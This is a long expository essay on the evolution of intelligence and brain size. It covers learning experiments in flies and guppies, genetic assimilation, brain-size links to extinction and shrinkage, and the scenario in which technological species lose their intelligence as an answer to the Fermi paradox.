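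Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, tested this kind of reasoning on fruit flies for 30 generations. The experiment varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how constant the best action was, and whether learning evolved depended on both together. In a second experiment, which lasted 40 generations, smells were the reliable guide for some populations and colours for others. Each population became better at learning from its reliable signal. Selection therefore improved particular kinds of learning, which is different from producing general intelligence.

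### Breeding flies that learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies in conditions where an inherited preference for one flavour was no help (Mery 2003, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*). They started with eight experimental and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly during three periods of three hours. In the first period, one of the jellies given to the experimental flies contained quinine, which flies avoid. The researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid in the third period on the jelly that had not contained quinine. Neither jelly contained quinine by then, so a fly had to remember which one had tasted bad. The flavour with quinine alternated between generations, so an inherited preference for orange would have been right only half the time.

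From about generation 15, the experimental flies clearly avoided the jelly that had contained quinine, while the control flies did not learn to avoid it under the same conditions. Mery estimates that by generation 23, better learning gave the experimental flies a 15% advantage in fitness. They learned from one 45-minute exposure, whereas the controls needed three to five. The experimental flies also still remembered three hours later, when the controls had forgotten. They also did better with apple and tomato jelly, which the experiment had not used before.

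The researchers stopped selecting for learning in generations 27 to 31, and some of the gain disappeared. We would expect this if being better at learning reduces fitness in other ways, but an insecticide accident had just shrunk some populations, so chance may have contributed.

Mery then looked directly for disadvantages in the learning lines. In one test, larvae from the learning and control lines competed for food against larvae of a standard laboratory strain. The two groups did equally well when yeast was plentiful, but the learning lines did worse when it was scarce. This disadvantage does not depend on whether a fly ever learns anything. Crossing the lines within each group did not change the result, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation.

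In another test, Mery trained flies every day for 24 days, changing the flavour they had to avoid each time. The training reduced egg-laying over time in the learning lines but not in the control lines, though only two of the five learning lines showed a clear decline. By the end, egg-laying had fallen most in the lines that were still learning best, which suggests that learning used resources that would otherwise have gone into eggs.

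### Breeding guppies with larger brains

Better learning does not necessarily require a larger brain, and Mery did not select for brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for it in 2013. They let pairs breed, then weighed the parents' brains and continued the lines with the young of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their bodies. They did this in three separate sets of lines.

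After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9% larger, relative to body size, than those of the small-brained lines. Large-brained females were better at learning to find food by the number of symbols on a card, but males showed no such difference in the experiment. Large-brained fish also had smaller guts (about 20% smaller in males and 8% in females) and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. These results fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis better than the comparison of mammal species does. But Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the number test was good evidence of better cognition.

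Kotrschal and colleagues chose which guppies would breed by their brain size, so larger brains could evolve even if they did the fish more harm than good. In the fly experiment, a better memory could spread only if flies that had it still laid more eggs on the right jelly after any loss of fertility. The guppy experiment is therefore evidence that brain size can change quickly and that larger brains have drawbacks, while the fly experiment shows that the benefits of learning can outweigh its drawbacks in the right environment.

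### How learned behaviour can become inherited

If the same lesson is useful in every generation, selection can gradually replace learning with inherited behaviour. Biologists call this genetic assimilation. Individuals born closer to the right behaviour have less to learn, so they leave more offspring. The process does not require parents to pass on what they have learned.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the process in 1987. Each of 1,000 organisms had 20 switches, and only one combination of settings was useful. Genes set each switch correctly or wrongly, or left it undecided. Without learning, a random set of fixed switches would be right about once in a million tries, and an organism with 19 correct switches would do no better than one with none, so selection could not favour organisms that came close.

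With learning, each organism could try 1,000 random settings of its undecided switches during its life. An organism born with ten correct switches and ten undecided ones had about a 62% chance of finding the correct combination. Organisms that found it earlier tended to have more offspring, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never found it. Each additional switch that was correct from birth was now an advantage because it halved the number of combinations left to try. Genes for wrong settings soon disappeared, and genes for correct ones became more common.

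But learning did not disappear, because many switches were still undecided after 50 generations. Hinton and Nowlan explained that once few switches remain undecided, there is little to gain from setting them genetically. With three left, an organism finds the combination after about eight of its 1,000 tries and loses less than 1% of its fitness. Inman Harvey later argued that chance also mattered, because the whole population descended from a few successful early organisms and the simulation had no mutation to replace the undecided genes they passed on. Learning also used up nothing but time. If undecided switches had needed energy-hungry tissue to keep them adjustable, selection against them would have been stronger.

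Mery studied how learning and inherited behaviour interact in real flies by rewarding the same flavour in every generation. In such a constant world, learning should have been more of a burden than a benefit, yet it still evolved, probably because the flies' inherited preferences were weak to begin with. Untrained flies laid only about 58% of their eggs on orange jelly, so p was far from 1 and remembering the quinine was still useful. When pineapple was the right choice, populations that could learn evolved a stronger inborn preference for it than populations that could not. Mery found that learning can also slow the evolution of an inborn preference, because a good learner behaves well whatever preference it inherits.

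A constant world may therefore favour learning for a while and inherited behaviour later. General intelligence should be harder to replace than one learned habit, because it helps with many kinds of problem, but it can become a net loss before instinct solves all of them. Suppose a brain lowers fitness by five units and raises it by one unit for each of ten kinds of problem it solves. The brain is still worthwhile after instinct has taken over four of them, but not after six.

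### How strong was selection on human brains?

Human brains grew a great deal as our lineage evolved. *Evolving a Field* (Roseman and Auerbach, 2026) estimates how strongly selection favoured this growth, using fossil brain sizes from the past two million years. The estimate is expressed as a selection gradient, which is the proportional change in fitness divided by the proportional change in a trait. A gradient of 0.3, roughly the average in studies of wild populations, means that an individual with 10% more of the trait leaves about 3% more offspring.

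Over intervals of 40,000 generations, the estimated selection gradient for hominin brain size was about 0.01, meaning that a 10% larger brain went with 0.1% more offspring. Over a single generation, the estimate was 1.67, or nearly 17% more offspring for the same increase. The short-term estimate is higher because it includes many back-and-forth changes that cancel out over time.

Even a gradient of 0.01 is probably too high, because Roseman and Auerbach calculated rates of change without regard to direction, which inflates the estimates. By their equation, a steady upward gradient of 0.01 would have made brains about 37 times larger in 40,000 generations, whereas hominin brains only roughly doubled in two million years. They still think chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, which was greater than random change would normally produce. But selection may have acted on a trait correlated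 with brain size rather than on brain size itself.

If the average pressure was so weak, a modest rise in costs or fall in benefits might have been enough to reverse it. But weak pressure doesn't show that the brain was of little use, because the gradient measures only the value of a slightly larger brain. It would be zero in a population that already had the best size, even if losing half the brain would be fatal. Roseman and Auerbach favour the view that hominins were following a best size that kept moving. If so, stability depends on whether the best size could move back down.

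### Rivals that keep the world unpredictable

Rivals can respond to an animal's solutions, whereas most of the other problems it faces do not change. A nut does not grow a harder shell because one monkey has learned to crack it. But if an animal always hides food in the same place, others can learn to steal it, and the fixed behaviour stops working. In the threshold example, p falls whenever rivals learn to exploit the inherited choice. Competition between intelligent animals could therefore keep their environment unpredictable indefinitely, which is the main reason to think that selection for intelligence might never stop.

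Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates use their intelligence mainly to deal with other members of their group. If success depends on being cleverer than one's rivals, the result is a social arms race in which an increase in everyone's intelligence leaves no one better off, and the next increase is as useful as the last.

The burden of supporting a more intelligent brain eventually stops such a race, but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Suppose that each level of intelligence above the population's average adds 4% to an animal's offspring, each level below subtracts 4%, and a brain of level x reduces offspring by x²/2 per cent. Selection favours slightly higher intelligence until x reaches 4, where the extra burden equals the extra benefit. Once the whole population is at level 4, every animal loses 8% to its brain and none has a lead. They would all do better at level 2, where the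 loss is only 2%, but a mutant at level 4 would then gain 8% from its lead and lose 8% to its brain, leaving it with no net loss while the others lost 2%. In a population at level 4, a mutant at level 2 would lose 10% in total, compared with 8% for the others. Level 4 is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, although it is wasteful for the population.

The result depends on how much a lead in intelligence is worth. If each level added only 1%, the stable level would be 1. Animals could also compete through strength, speed of breeding or weapons, and intelligence would decline if these became better ways to win. Some contests don't reward intelligence at all. When one animal hides in one of two places and another has to guess which, either can choose at random, and then greater intelligence doesn't help its opponent. An arms race in intelligence needs contests with new tactics to discover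 that stay useful long enough to be worth learning.

Direct evidence for social arms races is limited. The marsupial study found no effect of group living or mating system on brain size. Perl and colleagues found that ants from larger colonies did not have relatively larger brains. This is a poor test of rivalry, though, because sterile workers do not compete with one another to reproduce.

A more direct challenge comes from *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, whose mathematical model reproduces many, though not all, features of human brain evolution and development. In the model, brains expand to human size when individuals face many ecological challenges and cumulative culture keeps further learning useful. Neither cooperation nor competition causes the expansion. The model shows that a social arms race isn't necessary to explain how human brains became large, though other models might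 give rivals a larger role.

It also suggests another way for intelligence to remain useful. If each generation adds to what there is to learn, the benefits of a large brain need not level off once its owner has mastered the local plants and animals. This requires people to keep doing the learning themselves, which technology might change. Even then, rivalry could keep intelligence useful if more intelligent rivals still left more offspring.

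## Do large-brained lineages last, and do they keep their brains?

If a large brain is worth having only under some conditions, a large-brained lineage could die out when those conditions change, or it could survive with a smaller brain. Biologists have looked for both outcomes, mostly by measuring mammal skulls.

### Large brains and extinction in the past

Many of the world's large mammals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, while the climate was changing quickly and people were spreading into new continents. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the brain volumes of 50 of these extinct species with those of 291 living ones. For a given body mass, the living species had brains 83% larger on average.

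Much of this difference came from a few orders. Ground sloths, glyptodonts (giant relatives of armadillos) and the giant relatives of wombats had small brains, and almost none of the large species in their orders survived. The heaviest extinct sloth in the sample weighed 4.6 tonnes, while the heaviest living member of its order, an anteater, weighs about 24 kg. Elephants and their extinct relatives have large brains, and their losses were much less extreme. Their heaviest extinct species weighed 11 tonnes, and their heaviest living species weighs 3.9 tonnes. When the researchers allowed each order to have its own typical brain size, the difference between living and extinct species fell to 53%. When they accounted for the whole family tree, it fell to 14%.

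The 14% figure is the most informative because related species are not independent cases. Ground sloths had small brains, but many also lived in South America, where large mammals had never met human hunters. If they all died out because they had no experience with hunters, counting each species separately would overstate the risk of having a small brain.

Brain size helped to predict which species died out, even after accounting for how the species were related. In the fitted model, a brain 10% larger at the same body mass was associated with about a third lower odds of extinction. Body mass mattered more, explaining 81% of the variation by itself, and adding brain size raised this only to 84%.

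The survivors' brains had not been evolving faster than those of the species that died out. Dembitzer and colleagues conclude that large brains had evolved earlier for other reasons and happened to be useful when the crisis came.

Carnivores show a similar pattern over a much longer period. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study by the biologist Eric Abelson of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their body size were less likely to die out in any given period. Among animals the size of a weasel, those with brains twice as large had considerably lower odds of extinction. Brain size made little difference among the largest 10% of species, which fits poorly with the benefit Dembitzer and colleagues found among large mammals.

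### The opposite pattern today

Among living mammals, large brains seem to go with a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) studied 474 species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They used path analysis, which separates a direct link between two traits from a link that runs through other traits. They took each species' risk from the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List, which grades species from "least concern" to "critically endangered".

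Species with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning. Long pregnancies and late weaning were associated with a higher risk of extinction, since a population that breeds slowly takes longer to recover from losses. After accounting for these traits, the researchers found no remaining effect of brain size in mammals as a whole. Among primates, however, species with larger brains were still at higher risk.

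A large brain might still have a direct benefit that the study could not detect. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, those with larger brains tended to be at lower risk than other species that bred equally slowly. But the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

*Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) also found that living species with relatively large brains are more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies are small. Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction* reports a sample of 1,679 animals from 160 species. Its examples include the Cozumel raccoon and the Channel Island fox, which live only on the islands they are named after. A species with such a small range would be at risk whatever the size of its brain. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues object that Abelson did not account for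 reproductive traits.

It is unclear whether small-bodied species are the worst affected. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* reports work by Abelson suggesting the reverse, that large-brained small mammals cope better with changes to their surroundings. Todorov and colleagues found that among large-bodied marsupials, vulnerable species had larger brains than other species, but among small-bodied marsupials, they had smaller brains.

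### Why the results differ

The studies' different controls explain only part of their disagreement. The link between large brains and present-day extinction risk mostly disappears when we compare species that breed equally slowly. But if large brains make mammals breed slowly, as Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues argue, they still add to the risk indirectly. Dembitzer and colleagues also did not control for slow breeding, yet found that large-brained species survived more often. So having a large brain seems to have been helpful overall in one period and harmful in another.

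The two studies also measured different outcomes. The first looked at species that had died out, while the second used Red List grades, which are judgements about the risk of extinction. The species alive today also survived the earlier extinctions. If those extinctions removed the most vulnerable small-brained species, the small-brained species that remain may be unusually hardy.

A change in the kind of threat could also reverse the effect. Suppose that in good conditions, births add 50% a year to a small-brained species' population and deaths remove 30%, while births add 25% to a large-brained species' population and deaths remove 10%. The small-brained species grows by 20% a year and the large-brained one by 15%. If a long drought then doubles both death rates, the small-brained species shrinks by 10% a year, while the large-brained one still grows by 5%.

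If hunters instead kill an extra 17% of each species every year, the small-brained species grows by 3% a year and the large-brained one shrinks by 2%. If the large-brained species' intelligence helped it avoid half of these deaths, it would grow by 6.5% a year. Perhaps large-brained mammals could learn to avoid people with spears but not people with guns.

The kind of threat may matter. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that slow breeding was associated with higher risk among the 228 exploited species, but not among 40 species that faced habitat loss without exploitation. The second group is too small for a reliable comparison. The biologist Susanne Shultz told Inside Science that most of the species at risk face both threats.

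Intelligence may also be no help against habitat loss, even if it lets a monkey learn to open a new kind of fruit. Live Science quotes Abelson as saying that there is "no cognitive solution" for an animal whose forest is being bulldozed.

Fossils of the dog family show how suddenly a trait can start to matter for survival. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* compared the species that survived with those that died out at 17 points over about 32 million years. Being large and eating almost nothing but meat made no clear difference to survival until the end of the last ice age, when three species of this kind, including the dire wolf, disappeared from North America.

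Humans and their ancestors may have been causing extinctions for much longer. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found that large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew over the past four million years. Extinctions also followed changes in vegetation, and a correlation can't show that hominins were responsible. But hominins could have harmed large carnivores without hunting them, for example by taking their prey.

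If people are now the main danger to large-brained mammals, the Red List is a poor guide to how long high intelligence would normally last, because it shows how animals fare alongside a much more intelligent species. The 40 million years of carnivore fossils are more relevant to a species without such a rival, though no carnivore came close to human intelligence.

### Do more intelligent primates die out sooner?

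All these studies measured brains, but Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) tried to measure ability in *The ten-million-year explosion*. For 68 living primate species other than humans, they used a score based on how often researchers had reported tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food, adjusted for how much each species had been studied. They then used brain volume to estimate scores for humans and 68 extinct species.

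Species with higher scores had shorter branches on the primate family tree. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more intelligent species die out sooner. The pattern remained among the extinct species when the researchers reduced the influence of extreme cases such as Neanderthals.

But brain volume predicts the scores of individual species poorly. The tufted capuchin, with a 67 cm³ brain, scores higher than the western gorilla, with a 490 cm³ brain. The scores of extinct species depend only on brain volume, so they contain no separate information about intelligence. The researchers did not adjust brain volume for body size, so large-bodied primates may have died out sooner whatever their abilities.

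A branch length is the time from a species' split from its nearest relative in the tree to its extinction, or to the present if it is still alive, so it is also different from the species' lifespan. If two living monkey species split from each other a million years ago, both have branches one million years long, even if both survive for another ten million. Discovering a fossil of a closer relative would also shorten a species' branch without changing how long the species lived.

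Species that split more often will have shorter branches too. In a separate analysis of the extinct primates, the researchers estimated that species with higher scores both died out and gave rise to new species at higher rates. A lineage like this can last longer even though each of its species has a shorter life. Suppose each species splits in two at a constant rate λ and dies out at a constant rate μ. If λ is greater than μ, the chance that a lineage starting from one species eventually disappears is μ/λ. Compare two such lineages, with rates per million years:

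| | Splitting rate (λ) | Extinction rate (μ) | Average life of a species | Chance that the lineage eventually dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lineage | 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.7 million years | 75% |
| Fast lineage | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 million years | 50% |

So even if more intelligent species did have shorter lives, intelligent lineages would not necessarily be less stable.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues also doubt that the brain's energy use is the main reason intelligence might be dangerous for a lineage. They suggest that general intelligence is unusually vulnerable to harmful mutations because it relies on many mental systems working together. They cite an estimate that about 10,000 human genes affect cognitive ability. Their proposal is not yet established, but if it is right, a lineage could lose intelligence by accumulating mutations even where food was plentiful.

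### How often do primate brains shrink?

A lineage that survives may still evolve a smaller brain. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) used 37 living and 23 extinct species to estimate how primate brain and body size had changed. They found a general increase in brain size, as Venditti and colleagues did later, but no such trend in body size.

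But brains also became smaller in every major group of primates. Absolute brain mass fell on 10 of the 70 branches the researchers examined, and body mass also fell on all ten. Relative brain size fell on only three branches, in most cases because the body grew faster than the brain, not because the brain shrank. This may be why gorillas have small brains for their size.

On the branch leading to the mouse lemur, brain mass fell by about 47%, but body size fell even more, so relative brain size increased. Marmosets and their relatives also seem to descend from larger monkeys with larger brains.

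These figures probably underestimate how often brains have shrunk. They are based only on the two ends of each branch, so they would show no change if a lineage's brain grew by half and then returned to its original size. They also leave out differences within species. Montgomery and colleagues describe work by Andrea Taylor and Carel van Schaik, who found that one group of Bornean orangutans has smaller brains than other orangutans. Taylor and van Schaik suggest that selection reduced these brains because food was often scarce.

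### Islands and *Homo floresiensis*

Large animals often become smaller after many generations on an island, and their brains may shrink too. *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal from the Balearic Islands, had a reduced brain and sense organs, possibly because food was scarce. Researchers have reported similar reductions in island hippos and elephants.

The most important possible case is *Homo floresiensis*, the small human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain weighed about 380 g. How much its ancestors had lost depends on who they were, and the change in relative brain size also depends on its body mass, which was somewhere between 16 and 32 kg. Montgomery and colleagues' estimates, converted to percentages, are:

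| Possible ancestor | Change in brain mass | Change in relative brain size at 16 kg | At 24 kg | At 32 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* in general | −60% | −5% | −28% | −41% |
| Early *Homo* from Dmanisi, Georgia | −39% | +32% | 0% | −18% |
| *Homo habilis* | −27% | +15% | −8% | −29% |

Descent from any of the three possible ancestors would imply a large fall in absolute brain mass. But if *Homo floresiensis* was very light, its brain may have shrunk no more than we would expect from the change in its body mass. If it weighed 16 kg, the reduction from any of the three ancestors falls within the range seen in other primates.

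Montgomery and colleagues used the fossils known in 2010 and did not settle the ancestry of *Homo floresiensis*. They also considered a family tree on which it came from an early branch of *Homo*, not from any of these species, and again estimated that its brain had become smaller. Brains therefore probably shrank in some human relatives too, though this one case is uncertain.

### Smaller brains in mice and dogs

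Rodents provide better evidence that evolution can shrink the brain without just shrinking the whole animal. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, measured the skulls of rodents from high mountains and lower ground. In North American deer mice and African *Otomys* rats, the mountain animals had smaller brain cavities than lowland animals with skulls of the same length. A third group showed no significant difference, but it contained only 11 skulls.

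Some of the deer mice had grown up in a laboratory at sea level. Their parents came from either 4,350 m or 430 m above sea level. The difference in brain size between the two groups was larger than in wild mice, which suggests that the mountain mice had inherited smaller brains. It should have disappeared if thin air had only stunted the parents' brains directly. Nengovhela and colleagues think that low oxygen makes the brains of wild mountain mice swell slightly, which hides part of the inherited reduction. Keeping warm on a cold mountain takes a lot of energy, and mice there have less oxygen to release it from food, so selection may have favoured smaller brains, which use less energy.

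Domestication is the best-known cause of smaller brains. Relative to body size, dogs' brains are at least 24% smaller than wolves'. The usual explanation is that domestic animals no longer need to find their own food and mates or avoid predators, so a large brain is less useful to them. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* (Garamszegi and Kolm, 2024) tested whether this reduction was unusual for the dog family. The study used the body sizes and family tree of the other species to predict how large a dog's brain should be, then compared the prediction with the actual brain sizes of 11 ancient breeds.

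Eight of the breeds fell within the expected range, but the akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow had smaller brains than expected. On average, the ancient dog breeds had brains about 21% smaller than their body size would suggest. The common raccoon dog, a wild species, was the clearest exception in the family, with a brain about 44% smaller than its body size would suggest. It is the only member of the family that hibernates, and Garamszegi and Kolm suggest that long periods without food may have prevented it from keeping a large brain, though one species can't establish the cause.

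The dog's brain is much smaller than the wolf's, though not exceptional for the dog family. Wild conditions can produce brains as small relative to body size as those of domestic animals, or smaller, so a lineage can lose brain tissue without being domesticated.

Selection can also reverse changes in brain structure. *The secondary loss of gyrencephaly as an example of evolutionary phenotypical reversal* (Kelava, Lewitus and Huttner, 2013) argues that the ancestor of all mammals had a folded outer brain and that several lineages later became smooth-brained. One of these is the marmoset, whose developing brain still contains many of the cells that biologists once thought were found only in folded brains. Folding could perhaps return more easily than it first evolved, because part of what produces it is still there.

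### Does a smaller brain mean less ability?

None of these reductions shows by itself that an animal became less intelligent. A lineage could lose tissue that handled smell or vision and still solve new problems as well as before. It could also do the same work with less tissue, or keep its brain size while losing an ability. The harvester ants in the previous section evolved brains that used less energy per gram, and a similar improvement might let a mammal manage with a smaller brain.

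Comparisons between species do not settle how much ability goes with a given amount of brain tissue. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no sign that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish with larger brains have more ways of finding food or defending themselves, but behavioural data were missing for many species.

In living primates, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that absolute brain volume predicted the behavioural scores, but relative brain size did not clearly predict them. If ability depends on absolute volume, some of the ten branches on which Montgomery and colleagues found that brains became smaller may also have lost ability, even where relative brain size increased.

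The common marmoset has the lowest score of all the living primates in the sample, which seems to fit this idea but is very weak evidence that its ancestors were more intelligent. Similar animals can get very different scores. The yellow baboon has the second-lowest score, while the Guinea baboon, a close relative with a brain of nearly the same volume, scores higher than any living primate except humans and chimpanzees.

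The laboratory mice would allow a better test. Researchers could raise young from mountain and lowland parents together and give them problems that neither group had met before. If the mountain mice did worse at many kinds of problem, not just those that depend on one sense, that would be good evidence that selection had reduced their general ability along with their brains. Researchers can't test fossil animals this way, so we know much more about how brains shrank than about whether intelligence declined with them.

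### Has any lineage lost its technology?

Smaller brains have evolved many times, so large brains are not necessarily permanent. Losing cumulative technology would be a much greater change, and biologists know of no lineage that has lost it through evolution. *Homo floresiensis* comes closest to a possible example, but its small brain does not show that it had lost any of its ancestors' skills.

But humans are the only known lineage with open-ended cumulative technology, and we have not had it long enough to show whether it lasts. Our technology has become far more complex since the last ice age, even though our brains may have become somewhat smaller.

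## Could technology remove the need for intelligence?

No known lineage has lost its technology through evolution, but there is an argument that every technological species eventually would. If technology solves enough problems for people who could not solve them alone, those people will have as many children as anyone else, and selection will stop maintaining the intelligence that produced the technology.

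Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) develops this idea. Its explorers find the remains of many starfaring species, none of which stayed self-aware for its whole history. Ćirković's essay of the same name (2005) examines this as a possible answer to the Fermi question. On this view, the Galaxy would seem empty because technological species turn back into ordinary animals. *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi’s Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) argues that this answer is probably wrong.

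### How the scenario works

The adaptationist scenario assumes that natural selection is the main reason traits appear and persist. On this view, intelligence is no more special than the colour of a butterfly's wings. A lineage keeps it only while its more intelligent members leave more descendants.

Technology reduces the advantage of intelligence. A hunter who plans badly may starve, but a city dweller who does so can buy the same bread as everyone else. Ćirković and colleagues call this flattening the fitness landscape, meaning that differences between individuals have less effect on how many descendants they leave.

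Tasks that the species has mastered become instinctive. One of Schroeder's characters argues that our ancestors once had to think hard about throwing a spear, whereas we throw without thinking. A species that mastered physics in the same way could maintain its machines without thinking. The palaeontologist David Raup had already suggested in 1987 that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication by natural selection, without intelligence.

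Finally, the species spreads to many planets, where its technology depends on societies that can break down. The novel compares this to people who rely on sophisticated devices to live in a swamp. If a war or revolt stops the devices from working, the crocodiles take over again, because they only need to swim and eat. On each planet, some of the species' descendants adapt to living without tools and eventually replace the relatives who still need them. Dis, an ancient civilisation in the novel, foresees this and tries to prevent it. It can easily retake its lost worlds, but each time its descendants there again evolve to live without technology.

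### Consciousness, habit and intelligence

Schroeder's characters mostly talk about losing consciousness, and the argument equates this with losing intelligence. But a crocodile may be conscious without being able to solve many new problems, and perhaps a species could solve new problems without being conscious. Doing a task without thinking is different again, since an experienced driver who changes gear automatically can still learn to fly a plane.

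The spear example is also flawed because skills gained through practice are not inherited. Someone who practises throwing may stop thinking about it within weeks, but their children have to start again. Learned behaviour can become inborn through genetic assimilation, but only if it stays useful for many generations. An instinct for repairing steam engines would be of little use to most people today, about three centuries after the first practical engines were built. A species could therefore evolve instincts for its technology only after the technology had almost stopped changing.

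If everyone leaves the same number of descendants (a flat fitness landscape), selection does not act against large brains. Technology that makes food plentiful also makes a large brain less of a burden. A rich and peaceful civilisation would therefore be more likely to lose its intelligence through a build-up of harmful mutations than through selection for smaller brains.

Selection for smaller brains is more plausible after the technology fails and food becomes scarce. But a settlement whose machines have just stopped also faces many new problems, and intelligent people may be the most likely to survive. Ćirković and colleagues mention the view that intelligence is the capacity to stay adapted as conditions change, which would make it unlike most other traits. Less intelligent but well-adapted animals, such as crocodiles, would outcompete intelligent people only if they already lived there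 or if the collapse lasted long enough for similar animals to evolve.

### Could a civilisation protect itself?

Both papers object that a civilisation might deliberately prevent its own decline. It could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each taking over when the ones before it fail. These might include stored genomes, regular tests of each generation's abilities, and distant settlements that check on one another. Each mechanism would fail eventually, but the civilisation could keep adding new ones.

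Having several mechanisms helps enormously if they fail independently. If there are five and each is out of order 1% of the time, all five are out of order together for about one year in ten billion. But if a revolution that abolishes them all happens once every million years on average, the protection lasts only about a million years, however many mechanisms there are. A slow loss of intelligence could also disable them all, because somebody has to be able and willing to run them.

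Spreading to many worlds provides another kind of protection. Suppose each technological world loses its technology at a rate a and sends out settlers at a rate b, and that the settlers restore technology wherever they find it missing. If p is the fraction of worlds with technology, then

dp/dt = bp(1 − p) − ap.

If b is greater than a, p settles at 1 − a/b. If each world loses its technology once in a million years and sends out settlers once in 100,000 years, about 90% of worlds have technology at any time. Every world would fail repeatedly, as in the novel, but with enough worlds the civilisation could last far longer than any one of them. This protection also depends on worlds failing independently. If people everywhere were losing their intelligence at the same rate, nobody would be left to resettle the lost worlds.

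Ćirković and colleagues show that lasting protection is possible, which weakens Schroeder's claim that decline is inevitable. This is also a serious problem for the scenario as an answer to the Fermi question, since even a few well-protected civilisations might fill the Galaxy. But their argument doesn't show that a typical civilisation would protect itself.

### Machines, knowledge and mass extinctions

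Ćirković and colleagues also object that technological species may stop evolving in the usual biological way. They cite the historian of science Steven Dick, who suggested that cultural evolution could lead to a universe in which machines are the main form of intelligence. Machines could avoid the build-up of mutations by checking each copy against the original.

Selection can act on anything that makes copies of itself, including machines. Suppose two kinds of mining machine start in equal numbers. One has general intelligence and takes ten months to build a copy of itself, while the other can only mine and build, and takes nine. After 30 years of unrestricted growth, the simpler machines would outnumber the intelligent ones 16 to 1. Whether intelligence lasts among machines therefore depends on whether it helps them spread, or on whether someone controls their copying.

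Another objection is that if there were only a finite amount to learn, a species might eventually solve every problem and have no more use for intelligence. The astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov and the writer Vladimir Khlumov made an argument of this kind. Ćirković and colleagues reply that knowledge may be infinite. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no fixed set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic, and our universe may be one of infinitely many.

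They anticipate the objection that only useful knowledge matters, and reply that usefulness depends on culture and circumstances. This is true, but selection responds only to what affects the number of descendants. An endless supply of theorems to prove will not maintain large brains if the people who prove them have no more children than the people who don't. On the other hand, a species that had solved every problem might still need intelligence, because each generation would have to learn the solutions. Competition with rivals who keep inventing new tactics is a better reason to expect intelligence to stay useful.

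The objection from mass extinctions is weaker. Ćirković and colleagues argue that adaptation can't explain which species survive a sudden catastrophe, when luck may matter more than genes. They also describe a proposal by James Annis that gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous explosions in space, repeatedly set back life across the Galaxy until they became rare enough for intelligent species to spread. That would be a different answer to the Fermi question, but it would not show that intelligence lasts between catastrophes. The Earth has had five major mass extinctions in about 540 million years. At that rate, the chance of one in a given million years is about 1%, so selection would have plenty of time to remove intelligence in between.

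### Has there been enough time?

Ćirković and colleagues also ask whether the time needed for civilisations to rise and decline is consistent with the ages of planets. They write t_bio for the time life takes to evolve intelligence, t_up for the time a civilisation takes to reach its peak, and t_down for the time it takes to return to living without technology. They leave out the time needed to settle the Galaxy, roughly 10 million years, because it is comparatively short. For the oldest planets, they conclude that the scenario requires

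t_bio + t_up + t_down ≥ 3.7 billion years.

The figure of 3.7 appears to be a mistake. It comes from the inequality

t_planet + t_bio + t_up + t_down ≥ t_0,

where t_planet is the age of the Galaxy when the planet formed and t_0 is its age today. The difference t_0 − t_planet is the age of the planet, so the other three times must add up to at least that age. The first Earth-like planets formed about 9.3 billion years ago, which makes the bound 9.3 billion years for them and 6.4 billion for a planet of average age. We get 3.7 if we treat 9.3 billion years as the date when the planet formed and subtract it from a Galactic age of 13 billion years.

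The inequality also seems to be reversed. Suppose a civilisation appears 4.5 billion years after its planet forms and declines within 10 million years. If the planet is now 6.4 billion years old, the civilisation vanished almost 1.9 billion years ago, which is how the scenario is supposed to explain the silence. But the sum of the three times is only 4.51 billion years, so the inequality does not hold. If the decline took 3 billion years, the inequality would hold, but the civilisation would still be there for us to see.

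A better condition is that the civilisation either has not appeared yet or has already become undetectable. Let A be the planet's age, B the time from its formation to the appearance of a detectable civilisation, and D the time for which the civilisation stays detectable. We should then see nothing if

A < B or A > B + D.

If B is 4.5 billion years, a civilisation must become undetectable within 1.9 billion years of appearing on a planet of average age, or within 4.8 billion years on one of the oldest planets, so almost any decline would be fast enough.

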